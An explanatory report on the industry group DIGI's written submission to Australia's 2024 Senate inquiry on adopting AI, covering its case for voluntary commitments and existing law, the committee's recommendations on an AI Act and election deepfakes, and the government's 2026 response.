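# DIGI's evidence to the Australian Senate inquiry on adopting artificial intelligence, 2024

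## The Senate inquiry and DIGI's part in it

Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) is an Australian industry association for digital platform companies, including Google, Meta and TikTok. In 2024 it made a written submission to an Australian Senate committee's inquiry into the country's adoption of artificial intelligence. DIGI urged the committee to consider internationally coordinated voluntary commitments by AI companies. The committee later recommended a dedicated AI law. DIGI gave no oral evidence, but three of its largest members did, so a remark about "platforms" in the committee's reports may rest on one company's evidence rather than DIGI's.

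### The committee

The Senate is the upper house of Australia's federal parliament. It creates a select committee by resolution to examine one subject, and the committee ceases to exist when it delivers its final report. The committee can invite submissions, hold public hearings, summon witnesses and call for documents. It cannot make or amend laws, and ministers may accept all, some or none of its recommendations. The Senate, by a long-standing resolution, asks the government to respond to a committee's report within three months, but there is no automatic consequence if the government responds late or rejects every recommendation.

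The Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. Its brief, as printed in the Australian Senate's *Introduction and background*, was to report on the opportunities and impacts of AI for Australia under seven heads:

- recent trends, especially in generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or code);
- risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error;
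- emerging international approaches to reducing those risks;
- uses that benefit citizens, the environment or economic growth;
- ways to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia;
- threats from generative AI to democracy and trust in institutions;
- environmental impacts.

What the committee later quoted from DIGI falls mostly under the international approaches and the threats to democracy.

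Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired the committee, with the Greens' David Shoebridge as his deputy. The other members were Labor's Lisa Darmanin, who replaced Fatima Payman on 4 July 2024, the independent David Pocock, and James McGrath and Linda Reynolds from the Coalition, the conservative opposition. A seventh senator, Labor's Varun Ghosh, took part without being a full member. Labor held two of the six seats, so it could not have carried a report alone. The membership page of the final report, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), mistakenly lists Reynolds as Labor, which would give the party half the seats. She and McGrath wrote *Dissenting report* as the committee's Coalition members.

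The committee took written submissions until 10 May 2024, according to the International Publishers Association's *Australian Senate committee recommends action on AI*, though it evidently accepted some later. It counted 245 public submissions (the last appears on Parliament's list only as "Confidential"). It held six days of hearings: 20 May in Canberra, 21 May in Sydney, then in Canberra on 16 and 17 July, 16 August and 11 September.

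The inquiry's original deadline was 19 September. Two days earlier, the Senate extended it to 26 November so that the committee could examine any effect of generative AI on the United States election of 5 November. The committee therefore produced two reports. The first, the Australian Senate's *Interim report* (2024), covers AI, elections and democracy and makes five recommendations. It was tabled on 10 October 2024, though the final report gives the year as 2023, before the committee existed. The final report followed in late November 2024 with 13 recommendations. Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024) gives its length as 222 pages, including a dissent from the two Coalition senators and additional comments from the Greens and from Pocock.

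### What DIGI is

DIGI describes itself as a non-profit association that advocates for Australia's digital industry. The best evidence of its membership at the time of the inquiry is its letter of 1 July 2024 to the reviewer of Australia's Online Safety Act, which lists its "founding members" as Apple, Discord, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Twitch, Spotify, Snap, X and Yahoo (DIGI, 2024).

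"Founding member" seems to be a grade of DIGI membership that companies can still enter. In auDA's *Leaders of tech Q&A*, an earlier interview by the organisation that administers the .au internet domain, Sunita Bose spoke for DIGI and gave a shorter list of founding members, without Discord, Microsoft, Spotify or Twitch. She also named a second grade, associate members, which then included Change.org and the online marketplace Redbubble. The July 2024 letter lists only founding members, so a company missing from it could have been an associate. The membership has continued to change. When DIGI (2026) wrote to the Office of the Arts in June 2026, the members it named included Pinterest and HelloFresh, but not X or Linktree.

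None of these lists includes OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon, although Amazon owns Twitch. In 2024, DIGI was an association of platforms, some of which also build large AI models, and it did not represent AI developers as a class.

Besides lobbying, DIGI administers the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation, a voluntary code under which platforms undertake to act against false and misleading content. After the competition regulator's inquiry into digital platforms, the government set a policy that industry should write such a code. DIGI commissioned research from the UTS Centre for Media Transition, a university group in Sydney, published a discussion paper in October 2020, and launched the code on 22 February 2021. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the government's media regulator, oversees the arrangement. ACMA's *Disinformation and misinformation*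 lists eight signatories to the code: Adobe, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitch. Signing the code is separate from DIGI membership. Adobe, for example, signed it but is not on DIGI's list of founding members. DIGI revised the code after a review in 2022 and opened another review on 30 September 2025 (DIGI, 2025).

DIGI also led the drafting of industry codes under the Online Safety Act, together with Communications Alliance, a telecommunications industry body. DIGI says the work took 21 months and involved more than 285 industry participants. By July 2024, six of the codes were in force, with binding duties for social media services, search engines, app stores and others. Jennifer Duxbury, DIGI's director of policy, regulatory affairs and research, signed the July letter describing this work, in which she asked for regulation that was "risk based, proportionate and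 technologically neutral".

DIGI recommended voluntary commitments on AI while administering a voluntary code on disinformation, so it had both practical knowledge of how such schemes work and a stake in their reputation. The senators had reason to give weight to both, and critics of the disinformation code gave them evidence about DIGI's stake.

### Submission 155

DIGI is entry 155, between the Attorney-General's Department and Digital Rights Watch, in the Australian Senate's *Submissions and additional information*, Parliament's list of written evidence. The entry gives only DIGI's name, with no date, signatory or page count.

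DIGI's submission can be dated roughly from its place in the numbering. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, made submission 151, which reached the committee on 21 May 2024, according to the Productivity Commission's *Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). If the secretariat numbered submissions more or less in order of arrival, DIGI's arrived around the same time, after the formal closing date and about when the hearings began. This is a guess and could be wrong by some weeks, but only a much larger error would put the submission after September, when the government published its detailed plans for AI law.

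This account of DIGI's argument relies on what the Australian Senate committee quoted and paraphrased. The main passage is three consecutive paragraphs in the interim report's second chapter, *Impacts of AI on democracy*. DIGI began by arguing that rules for AI need to be flexible and adaptable, and so voluntary commitments by the AI industry should be considered, particularly at the international level. It said voluntary principles would allow a "rapid and internationally coordinated approach to AI governance" and could strengthen economic opportunities by keeping Australia from lagging behind its major trade partners or diverging from them.

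DIGI then offered two examples. The first was a set of commitments on safety, security and trust that a group of major technology companies made at a White House summit in 2023, including one to help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content. The second was the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, signed in February 2024. The committee reported twenty-five signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of those five were DIGI members.

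The committee used these passages under a heading on voluntary measures, in a report confined to elections, and naturally chose sentences that fitted the heading. The passages therefore don't show that DIGI opposed legislation in general, or that it wrote mostly about voluntary schemes.

### Who spoke for the industry

DIGI gave only written evidence to the inquiry, and no senator questioned it on the public record. It is not among the witnesses listed in Appendix 2 of the Australian Senate's final report. The list of answers to questions on notice, which witnesses answer in writing during or after a hearing, has 59 entries, none of them from DIGI.

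The table compares DIGI's record with those of eight technology companies and associations that do appear. It shows their appearances and how many entries each has on the list of written answers.

| Organisation | Submission | Hearing in 2024 | Entries for written answers | DIGI founding member, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Information Industry Association | 73 | 21 May | 0 | No |
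| Tech Council of Australia | 74 | 21 May | 1 | No |
| Adobe | 24 | 16 July | 2 | No |
| Atlassian | 89 | 17 July | 1 | No |
| Amazon | 184 | 16 August | 5 | No (its subsidiary Twitch was) |
| Google | 145 | 16 August | 6 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 158 | 16 August | 1 | Yes |
| Meta | 220 | 11 September | 3 | Yes |
| DIGI | 155 | None | 0 | – |

The Tech Council and the Australian Information Industry Association are separate from DIGI and did not testify on its behalf. Nor did the companies, including the three that were DIGI members. Google's representatives explained how Google labels AI-generated images, and Meta's answered questions about training data, but each described only their own firm's practice. An association usually takes a position its members can all accept, which may say less than any one of them would say for itself, or something different.

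OpenAI and BSA | The Software Alliance, another industry association, also made submissions but are not listed as witnesses. The committee's lists don't show whether it invited DIGI, so it is unclear whether DIGI declined to appear or was not asked. Because DIGI did not appear, its claims stayed as it had first made them, whereas Google and Meta had to defend theirs under questioning and then again in writing, and the committee could quote those exchanges.

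On 17 October 2024, DIGI appeared before a different Senate inquiry, held by the Environment and Communications committee, into a bill to combat misinformation and disinformation. The government had introduced the bill on 12 September, the day after the AI committee's last hearing. The Australian Senate's *Additional Documents* for the bill inquiry include a further document from DIGI, received on 1 November. DIGI's October testimony is not part of its evidence on adopting AI, but the two records are easy to confuse because the subjects overlap and Darmanin and Pocock questioned witnesses in both inquiries.

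### The government's consultation on AI law

The government was also consulting on AI while the senators were taking evidence, and DIGI could take account of what the government had published by the time it wrote. The consultation began in June 2023 with a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. Officials asked, among other things, how far existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, privacy, copyright and online safety, already dealt with the risks of AI. In its interim response, published on 17 January 2024, the government said it would consider mandatory safeguards for AI in high-risk settings. It also said it would work with industry on voluntary labelling and watermarking (embedding a signal in AI output so that people or software can identify it).

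The detailed plan came later. On 4 September 2024 the industry minister released a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, meaning uses of AI likely enough to cause serious harm that special legal duties should apply. There were ten guardrails. Organisations developing or deploying such systems would have to:

1. set up an accountability process;
2. manage risks;
3. protect their systems and govern their data;
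4. test models and monitor them in use;
5. keep humans able to intervene;
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output;
7. let those affected challenge the results;
8. share information along the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. undergo conformity assessments, which are formal checks that they comply.

The government also proposed three options for putting these duties into law. Under Option 1, it would adapt existing laws one area at a time, adding the guardrails where they were needed. Under Option 2, Parliament would pass a framework law with common definitions and duties, then amend existing laws so that current regulators could apply them. Option 3 was a new AI Act covering the whole economy, with its own system of enforcement. The options differ in who enforces the duties and how many gaps remain between regimes. Option 1 would disrupt existing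 law least but could leave some uses of AI without a regulator, while Option 3 would close those gaps but could duplicate duties that companies already have.

When the paper came out, submissions to the committee had been closed for almost four months and five of the six hearing days were over. Meta was the only witness on the remaining day, 11 September, so it was the only technology company that senators could question in public after the paper's release. Consultation on the guardrails ran until 4 October, according to SBS News, and the committee recommended Option 3 in November. DIGI had not seen the three options when it wrote Submission 155. The submission can be compared with the idea of a general AI law, but it does not judge the ten guardrails or support any of the three options.

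The Australian Government (2026) tabled its formal reply to both of the committee's reports in the House of Representatives on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the final report. The Senate asks for a reply within three months.

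## DIGI's case on AI regulation and the committee's answer

### The argument for flexible rules

The committee's interim report quoted DIGI on voluntary commitments, and its final report, seven weeks later, quoted DIGI on existing law. Together, the two passages make a stronger argument about regulation than either does alone.

DIGI's argument began with how quickly AI changes. A statute that names particular techniques or products may be out of date before any regulator can enforce it. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is one example, though the committee did not attribute it to DIGI. The Canadian government introduced the bill in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the House of Commons was still reviewing it in September 2024, according to the Australian Senate's final report.

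Voluntary principles avoid that delay and can easily apply across borders. A few companies, most of them American, supply the largest AI models to much of the world. If those companies change how they test or label a model, Australians get the changed product without Parliament passing a law. This is why DIGI cited the White House commitments of 2023. Google, Meta and Microsoft, all DIGI members, were among the first to make them.

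DIGI's third point was that Australia should neither lag behind its major trading partners nor diverge from them. Deloitte Australia, another submitter, told the committee that compatible rules make it simpler for a business to use AI in several countries and leave less room to exploit differences between national rules. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' submission cited the Productivity Commission's advice against rules stricter than those overseas. Because Australia is a small market, a developer facing a duty that exists only there might delay releasing a product instead of redesigning it.

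According to the Australian Senate's final report, DIGI also pointed out that existing Australian rules already cover many uses of AI. It urged the government to consider clarifying and strengthening those rules before enacting any law specific to AI. Voluntary commitments would therefore add to binding law, which still applies when an employer uses software to discriminate or a company publishes a misleading advertisement written by AI.

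That position is about the order of steps, and it leaves room for an AI law later if gaps remain. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, recommended much the same order to the committee. She favoured using existing laws first, adapting them where appropriate, and then regulating specifically for any new problems AI has created. She didn't speak for any technology company, which is some reason not to dismiss the position as self-interest.

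In its discussion of AI law, the committee did not report any view from DIGI on how to divide legal duties between the company that develops a model and the business that uses it.

### The case for binding law

Reset.Tech, a policy group that campaigns for tighter rules on digital platforms, criticised the voluntary part of this argument. In a passage quoted in the Australian Senate's interim report, it told the committee that platforms decide from minute to minute how to manage the risks of generative AI, but that nothing compels them to "show their workings" to Australian regulators or to change their policies. If Reset.Tech is right, nobody outside the company can tell whether a flexible policy is working.

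Reset.Tech had made a related complaint in its response to the government's 2023 discussion paper. It argued that letting industry draft a code under the Online Safety Act had resulted in lower safety standards in Australia than elsewhere. DIGI had co-led the drafting of codes under that Act, so the criticism concerned its own work. Those codes are binding, however, so Reset.Tech was objecting to companies writing the rules rather than to their being free to ignore them.

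The Human Rights Law Centre wanted a statute modelled on the European Union's AI Act. It stressed that the European law makes developers and deployers (the organisations that put AI systems to use) keep detailed documentation. A similar requirement would partly address Reset.Tech's concern, since a regulator or a court could examine the documents.

The government had also concluded that existing law was inadequate. In its September 2024 proposals paper on mandatory guardrails, it called the current regulatory system "not fit for purpose to respond to the distinct risks that AI poses". It gave several reasons:

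- Many laws assume that a human being acts or decides, and so do not make clear who answers for an AI system.
- A person harmed by AI may be unable to get redress without knowing how the system works.
- Gaps in knowledge about how developers train models make it hard to choose the right policy.
- It is uncertain which remedies people could obtain, or how they would enforce their rights.

The industry minister, Ed Husic, announced the proposals in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, saying that Australians wanted stronger regulation and businesses wanted clarity. Some of the industry agreed. The Australian Information Industry Association's *AIIA Welcomes Australian Government's AI Mandatory Guardrails Proposal and Voluntary Standard* (2024) urged the government to adopt the guardrails swiftly so that they would be in place before the next election.

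DIGI could accept every item on the government's list, because it had asked for existing laws to be clarified and strengthened. For example, Parliament can amend an unclear discrimination statute to say that an employer is responsible for its software. The two sides disagree about whether Parliament should make such changes one statute at a time or pass a single law that covers everything.

The voluntary commitments are harder to defend. Respondents to the government's consultation warned that companies may underestimate risks when assessment is voluntary or when they assess themselves. Existing law would do little about risks that nobody has disclosed.

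The Kingston AI Group, made up of Australian AI professors, took a middle position. It opposed "a static legislated set of requirements" for reasons close to DIGI's, but it wanted an official audit body to hold AI companies to the statements they make about their products. Companies could still move quickly under this arrangement.

### The committee's answer

The committee cited DIGI once in its discussion of risk-based regulation, for the point about existing laws. It set out the government's list of gaps two paragraphs later. In its conclusions, it answered the argument without naming DIGI.

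The committee also wrote that support for adapting existing laws came "particularly from the big tech companies developing general purpose AI models". This was slightly odd, because DIGI was the only one of the submitters and witnesses it had just cited for that position, or something near it, that represented such companies. The others were the public broadcaster SBS, the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia and the Human Rights Commissioner. The companies may well have said the same in their own submissions, but the view was much more widely held than the committee's summary suggests.

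In Recommendation 1, the committee called for a new law dedicated to high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, which was Option 3 in the government's paper. It rejected only adapting existing laws because the result would be siloed and inconsistent. It also argued that AI changes so fast that Parliament might have to keep revising many separate Acts, whereas a dedicated law would leave one statute to update. Intentionally or not, this answered DIGI's argument that rapid change was a reason for caution about new legislation.

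The committee used the trade argument in the same way. It said a standalone Act would fit the approaches, or intended approaches, of the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the state of Colorado. Australia could not match all its trading partners at once, and DIGI's premise did not clearly support voluntary rules. By late 2024 the European Union had a binding Act in force, and China, Australia's largest trading partner, had been issuing binding AI regulations since 2021.

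Under Recommendation 2, the new law would define high-risk uses by general principles, supplemented by a non-exhaustive list of examples. The committee reasoned that a list alone might miss new uses, while principles alone might leave businesses unsure of their position. The Tech Council of Australia had supported this combination. This approach would give DIGI some of the flexibility it wanted, but within a binding law.

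Recommendation 3 was harsher on the industry. The committee wanted the list to include general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and much of its reasoning was about how the developers had behaved. It complained that Amazon, Google and Meta had appeared before it but showed "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" about training data and other subjects. DIGI was not there, but a voluntary system depends on companies being willing to explain what they do, and three obvious candidates for such a system had frustrated the senators who questioned them.

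One difficulty with Recommendation 3 is that it puts general-purpose models on a list of high-risk uses, although a model is not a use. The government's paper had observed that the same AI system may be very low risk in one sector and high risk in another, which is the usual reason for regulating uses. The best defence of the recommendation is that a fault in a general-purpose model can spread to every product built on it, including products its developer did not foresee. The committee also thought that firms rich enough to develop these models could afford to comply.

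The committee left two parts of DIGI's case unanswered. It did not explain why the government should not finish repairing existing laws first and then see what gaps remained, although its worry about rights that "fall through the cracks" in the meantime suggests a reply. It also did not assess the White House commitments when it chose among the three options. Its doubts about voluntary codes are in the interim report and concern elections.

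The committee was divided on how far to regulate AI. Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds wanted safeguards that would not hold back jobs and productivity. They did not accept that every use of AI affecting people at work should count as high-risk. They commented on all 13 recommendations but, as the Australian Government (2026) pointed out in its response, offered no alternatives. Independent senator Pocock supported legislation and wanted it sooner.

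### One language model, two uses

Suppose a shoe retailer licenses a large language model to write advertisements. A year later, the retailer uses the same model to rank job applications. The model marks down applicants with employment gaps, so it tends to reject women who have taken time off to raise children.

Under voluntary commitments, the developer may have tested the model before release, published an account of its limits and promised research on bias. It could also forbid customers to use the model for hiring. It could do all of this within weeks, which is the advantage DIGI had in mind. But the retailer has promised nothing, and a rejected applicant has no right to learn that software ranked her. She also cannot enforce a promise the developer made in Washington.

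Adapting existing laws would do more for the applicant. Consumer law already covers the advertisements, and discrimination law already covers hiring. Parliament could amend discrimination law to make clear that the retailer is responsible for the model's rankings. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will also require the organisations it regulates to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests are substantially automated, and what kinds of personal information those decisions use. If the rule covers this retailer's system, the applicant could find out that the retailer uses software to sort applications, but not that her career break had counted against her. Without knowing that, she may never suspect discrimination.

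Under Recommendations 1 to 3, the retailer's use of AI to write shoe advertisements would ordinarily be low-risk, but using it to screen applicants would almost certainly be high-risk, as it is under the European Union's Act. The guardrails would then require the retailer to test the screening system, keep a person able to intervene, tell applicants about the AI and let them challenge the result. The retailer might find the problem in testing, before it rejected anyone.

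The developer would have duties too, even if all its customers used the model only to write slogans, because Recommendation 3 lists the model itself. The committee left unclear what duties a retailer would have if it used a listed model only for advertisements. If the retailer took on all the duties of a high-risk deployer, the law would be as heavy-handed as DIGI's members might fear. The committee's reasoning was about developers, so it probably did not intend this, but Parliament would have had to make that clear.

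The example suggests that DIGI was right about the reach of existing law but too optimistic about how much it helps someone who doesn't know what has happened to her. Existing law mostly deals with harm after it occurs, when a person who can show it complains, while the guardrails would make organisations look for harm beforehand.

### Later evidence

Two of DIGI's claims can be tested against what happened after 2024. The first is that companies' voluntary commitments are worth having. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On the promise to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and 11 companies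 scored zero.

A low score may mean that a company kept its commitment but didn't publish evidence of it, especially on security, where there are good reasons for secrecy. So the study doesn't prove that the companies broke their commitments. But it does support Reset.Tech's complaint, because two years after the first commitments, outsiders often could not tell whether companies had kept them. Given the range of scores, a voluntary scheme may work quite well for the most forthcoming company but hardly at all for the rest.

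DIGI's other claim, that Australia should stay in step with its trading partners, has become harder to apply. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Canada's bill lapsed the same month, when its parliament was prorogued. But South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026. The European Union kept its Act, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems. Two of the four jurisdictions that the committee had named as models for Australia had therefore moved away from what it described. The trade argument for an Australian AI Act is weaker than it was in 2024, but the argument for voluntary rules isn't necessarily stronger, because a company that sells in South Korea or the European Union has to prepare for binding law anyway.

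In Australia, official advice moved towards DIGI's position on existing law. Pollock (2025) reports that in August 2025 the Productivity Commission recommended regulating AI through existing laws and regulatory structures. The Commission expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, and warned that poorly designed regulation could stifle adoption. It also advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had reviewed existing laws for gaps, which is close to the order DIGI had proposed. In October, a review published by the Treasury (2025) found that existing consumer law protects Australians who use AI.

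The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, thought the Productivity Commission had misjudged the technology. It accepted that conventional regulation can work well for some forms of AI, but argued that advanced general-purpose systems are different, partly because nobody knows how their capabilities will develop. This is a better argument for Recommendation 3 than the committee's complaints about evasive witnesses. If a model's capabilities are unpredictable, a regulator that waits for gaps to appear in consumer or employment law may find them only after people have been hurt.

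### What the government decided

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and kept existing law at its centre. Husic, who had proposed the guardrails, had left the industry portfolio in May. In *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's section on regulation, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described work under way in many fields, including healthcare, medical device software and national security.

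In 2026, Australia's Labor government formally responded to the committee, which also had a Labor chair. Part 3 of the response covers Recommendations 1, 2 and 3 together with several others, without marking any of them as accepted or rejected. The government said that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI. It did not promise an AI Act or mention the ten guardrails. In practice, it had refused Recommendation 1 and chosen not to introduce the law the committee asked for. This also ruled out Recommendations 2 and 3, which depended on the same legislation.

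The government funded an Australian AI Safety Institute, with $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute will test the most advanced models and advise ministers and regulators on keeping the law up to date. It could help find the gaps that DIGI wanted the government to look for, but it will not be a regulator, so it will have to persuade others to close them.

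This outcome is weaker than any of the three options in the 2024 paper. Even Option 1, which the committee rejected as inadequate, would have written the guardrails into existing laws. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Submission to the Senate Standing Committee on Environment and Communications* (2026), sent to a later inquiry, called the resulting framework "voluntary, fragmented and ex post" ("ex post" means that it acts after the harm). "Voluntary" goes too far, since privacy, consumer and discrimination laws are binding, but "fragmented" and "ex post" are close to what the committee had warned of.

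DIGI got much of what it had asked for on existing laws, though nothing in the response suggests that its submission was the reason. The Productivity Commission had made a similar case much more recently. DIGI did not get a system built on industry promises. Also in Part 3, the government repeated its commitment to legislate a Digital Duty of Care, which would oblige technology companies, including many of DIGI's members, to make their products safer for Australian users and to have systems against a range of online harms.

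## Voluntary commitments or law for election deepfakes

### The gap in electoral law

The committee examined voluntary commitments most closely when discussing election deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI that realistically shows a person doing or saying something they did not.

Section 321D of the Commonwealth Electoral Act requires electoral material to state who authorised it. Section 329 makes it an offence, during an election period, to publish something likely to mislead voters about casting their vote, and the courts have read it very narrowly. A fake video of the electoral commissioner telling people to vote by text message could therefore be an offence, but one of the opposition leader promising to abolish the pension probably would not be if the party behind it had properly authorised it. Shoebridge, in *Additional comments from the Australian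 Greens*, said a properly authorised deepfake of either party leader would be legal.

The leader could still ask a court for an injunction or damages, but that may take too long. In a law journal article quoted in the Australian Senate's interim report, Andrew Ray pointed out that many Australians now vote before election day. A deepfake released during that period leaves a politician very little time to respond.

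The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC, 2024), which runs federal elections, told the committee that no law required labels on AI-generated electoral material, so the AEC would depend on others to identify such material. Tom Rogers, the commissioner, said in the AEC's *Opening Statement* (2024) that his agency lacked the legal tools and technical capability to deal with false AI content, even when it concerned how to vote. He wanted clear warnings on all AI-generated election material but did not call for a blanket ban, according to InDaily's *AI warning for next federal election* (2024).

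Rogers also did not want his staff to judge whether political claims were true, because he thought this carried "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality". This was a problem for supporters of a ban on deceptive deepfakes, since someone would have to decide which ones were deceptive.

### What the Tech Accord promised

DIGI offered the committee a model in the Tech Accord, which technology companies announced in Munich on 16 February 2024. Its full text, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), defines the problem as convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that either deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other important figures, or give voters false information about when, where or how to vote. This definition includes the fake pension promise, which section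 329 does not cover.

The signatories made eight commitments:

1. develop technology to identify realistic AI-generated images or certify where content came from;
2. assess their models for the risk of producing deceptive election content;
3. seek to detect such content on their platforms;
4. seek to "appropriately address" what they detect;
5. share tools and good practice with other companies;
6. tell the public how they deal with deceptive content;
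7. keep consulting civil society groups and academics;
8. support public education about the risks.

They promised only to "seek" to detect deepfakes and to work towards attaching machine-readable labels "as appropriate". They did not promise to remove anything, and they excluded research demonstrations and models intended mainly for business customers. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, objected in 2024 that the pledges were unenforceable and included no way to measure progress.

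DIGI cited the accord as evidence that voluntary schemes can be quick and international, and it was a good example of both. OpenAI and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs signed the same text as Meta and TikTok, so the accord covered both companies whose tools can make deepfakes and companies whose platforms spread them. Australia would have had trouble covering all of them by statute within months. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 companies, including six of the thirteen members that DIGI listed in July 2024: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap, TikTok and X.

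However, the accord had an obvious defect as a model for Australia, because the companies agreed to take these steps "through 2024" and the next federal election was not due until 2025. The accord also did not bind political parties. If an Australian party authorised a deepfake of its opponent, each platform would have to decide whether it was deceptive or was political expression that the platforms had agreed to take care to protect.

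### Watermarks and labels

Much of what the signatories promised depended on distinguishing AI-generated content from other content, and the usual proposal for doing this was watermarking. Most AI watermarks are invisible and need software to read them, though a company can also put a visible mark on an image or video.

The Tech Council of Australia and the Australian Human Rights Commission both supported watermarking. Google said it was committed to watermarking the output of its products and was developing a tool for images. Microsoft was "actively exploring" the idea. Amazon watermarked images from its Titan generator but called its technology "incomplete". Adobe described Content Credentials, a related system that attaches a record of who made a file, when and with what tools.

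Watermarking works only if the person making a deepfake uses a tool that adds the watermark and then leaves it there. The Tech Council warned that bad actors might also forge watermarks, which could discredit genuine recordings. An invisible watermark alerts viewers only if the platform detects it and displays a warning. Google told the committee that it identified AI-generated content in its products through context and information from creators rather than through watermarks. Meta said it might add a visible label where content created a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.

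In its submission, the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology suggested gradually pressing platforms to exclude or demote content that failed authentication standards. This would give creators a reason to watermark their content, but it might also suppress genuine footage from people whose old phones don't support the standards.

### South Korea's ban and the objections to it

Several submitters preferred that Australia follow South Korea's approach. In December 2023, South Korea amended its election law to ban making, editing, distributing or posting deepfakes for campaigning in the 90 days before an election. Its electoral authority reportedly detected 388 breaches before the general election of 10 April 2024, and the committee cited local reporting that the material had been taken down.

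The number shows that the authority enforced the ban, but it doesn't measure how well the ban worked, since nobody knows how many deepfakes the authority missed or the ban deterred. Edward Santow of the UTS Human Technology Institute told the committee that South Korea had needed more than a new law. It had also given its regulator the resources to enforce it, and the regulator could work closely with social media companies to get material removed quickly. Australia would have needed the companies' cooperation even with a ban.

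Google's Lucinda Longcroft said a law on election deepfakes should not be open to partisan or political use. This is a reasonable worry, and the UNSW Allens Hub, a university research group, gave the committee an example. It said India's strict rules for online media had increased executive power and censorship of digital media companies. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, accepted that AI disinformation could harm human rights, but wanted precise definitions and enough transparency for citizens to see how any law was operating. The Australian Constitution also contains an implied freedom of political communication, so a badly drafted ban might not survive a court challenge.

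A voluntary scheme also requires someone to make political judgements. If Google or Meta removes a video of a candidate, it has decided what voters may see on its platform, and outsiders may not be able to find out why. Reset.Tech's complaint that platforms need not show regulators their reasoning applies here too. Reset.Tech suggested requiring generative AI companies to stop their tools from creating deepfakes of Australian parliamentary candidates. This rule would be easier to apply than a test of truth, but it would also prevent obvious parodies.

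### The record of DIGI's own code

The Centre for the Public Square, part of the think tank Per Capita, gave the committee a more direct reason to doubt voluntary schemes when it said that DIGI's disinformation code had proven ineffectual.

The media regulator's findings were more mixed. ACMA (2023) found that DIGI's revision of the code had addressed some pressing issues, such as by improving the definition of harm and making it easier for smaller platforms to sign. But ACMA (2024) saw little or no improvement in the quality of the platforms' latest reports, and said Australians "cannot be confident that platforms are delivering on code commitments". It wanted each company to publish data on every outcome it had promised.

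A year later, ACMA (2025) reported that most signatories had modestly improved their Australian data. They were also acting on fewer pieces of content, and support for independent fact-checking seemed to be stalling. This fall might mean that there was less false content or that platforms were doing less about it. Calling the scheme "ineffectual" therefore goes a little further than ACMA did. The regulator's main complaint was that it could not tell whether the scheme was working, which is nearly as damaging because the scheme relies on public reporting.

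### The committee's compromise

The committee accepted that voluntary measures were providing "some mitigation" while governments worked out their laws. But it was not convinced that voluntary codes would ever deliver a comprehensive and robust system for watermarking or for controlling how parties and candidates used AI. It thought a law like South Korea's could be effective and was worth considering.

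Even so, the committee did not recommend passing such a law before the 2025 election. It said there was probably not enough time to consult on and enact a properly designed scheme. It had not settled how to protect parody, satire and educational uses, or who would enforce the law given that the AEC did not want to. It also noted that those responsible could range from candidates to foreign governments, and that their intentions would be hard to prove.

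The Australian Senate lists five recommendations from the interim report:

1. The government should implement voluntary codes on watermarking and credentialling (attaching records of origin) before the next federal election.
2. It should thoroughly review binding options, including mandatory codes for AI developers and platforms and bans during election periods, so that it could legislate before the election of the 49th Parliament.
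3. Any law on AI-generated political material should fit with the mandatory guardrails, the misinformation bill and planned laws on truth in political advertising.
4. The mandatory guardrails should apply to AI used in elections and politics.
5. The government should look at ways to improve AI literacy, including among parliamentarians.

The 2025 election chose the 48th Parliament, and the deadline for the review was the election after that. Information Age's *Misinformation in federal election a near certainty* correctly referred to 2028, but InnovationAus' *Inquiry stops short of election ban on AI deepfakes* reported that the review was due before May 2025.

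The committee's short-term position was thus close to DIGI's, but it rejected voluntary rules as a lasting answer. Its argument about time is not fully convincing, because South Korea changed its law about four months before its election and the committee had roughly seven. But South Korea did not have to satisfy the Australian Constitution, and a disputed law introduced just before a campaign could itself have damaged trust in the result.

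The other senators were unhappy with this compromise for opposite reasons. The AAP news report *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election* said four of the six members had clashed over the interim report's contents and that it lacked majority endorsement, although the final report called it the "majority interim report".

Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds did not oppose voluntary codes in principle but reserved their position until after the American election. They welcomed a review but would not support rushed legislation, fearing that a hasty ban on speech would be worse than the problem. They strongly opposed the third recommendation because they objected to the misinformation bill and to laws on truth in political advertising.

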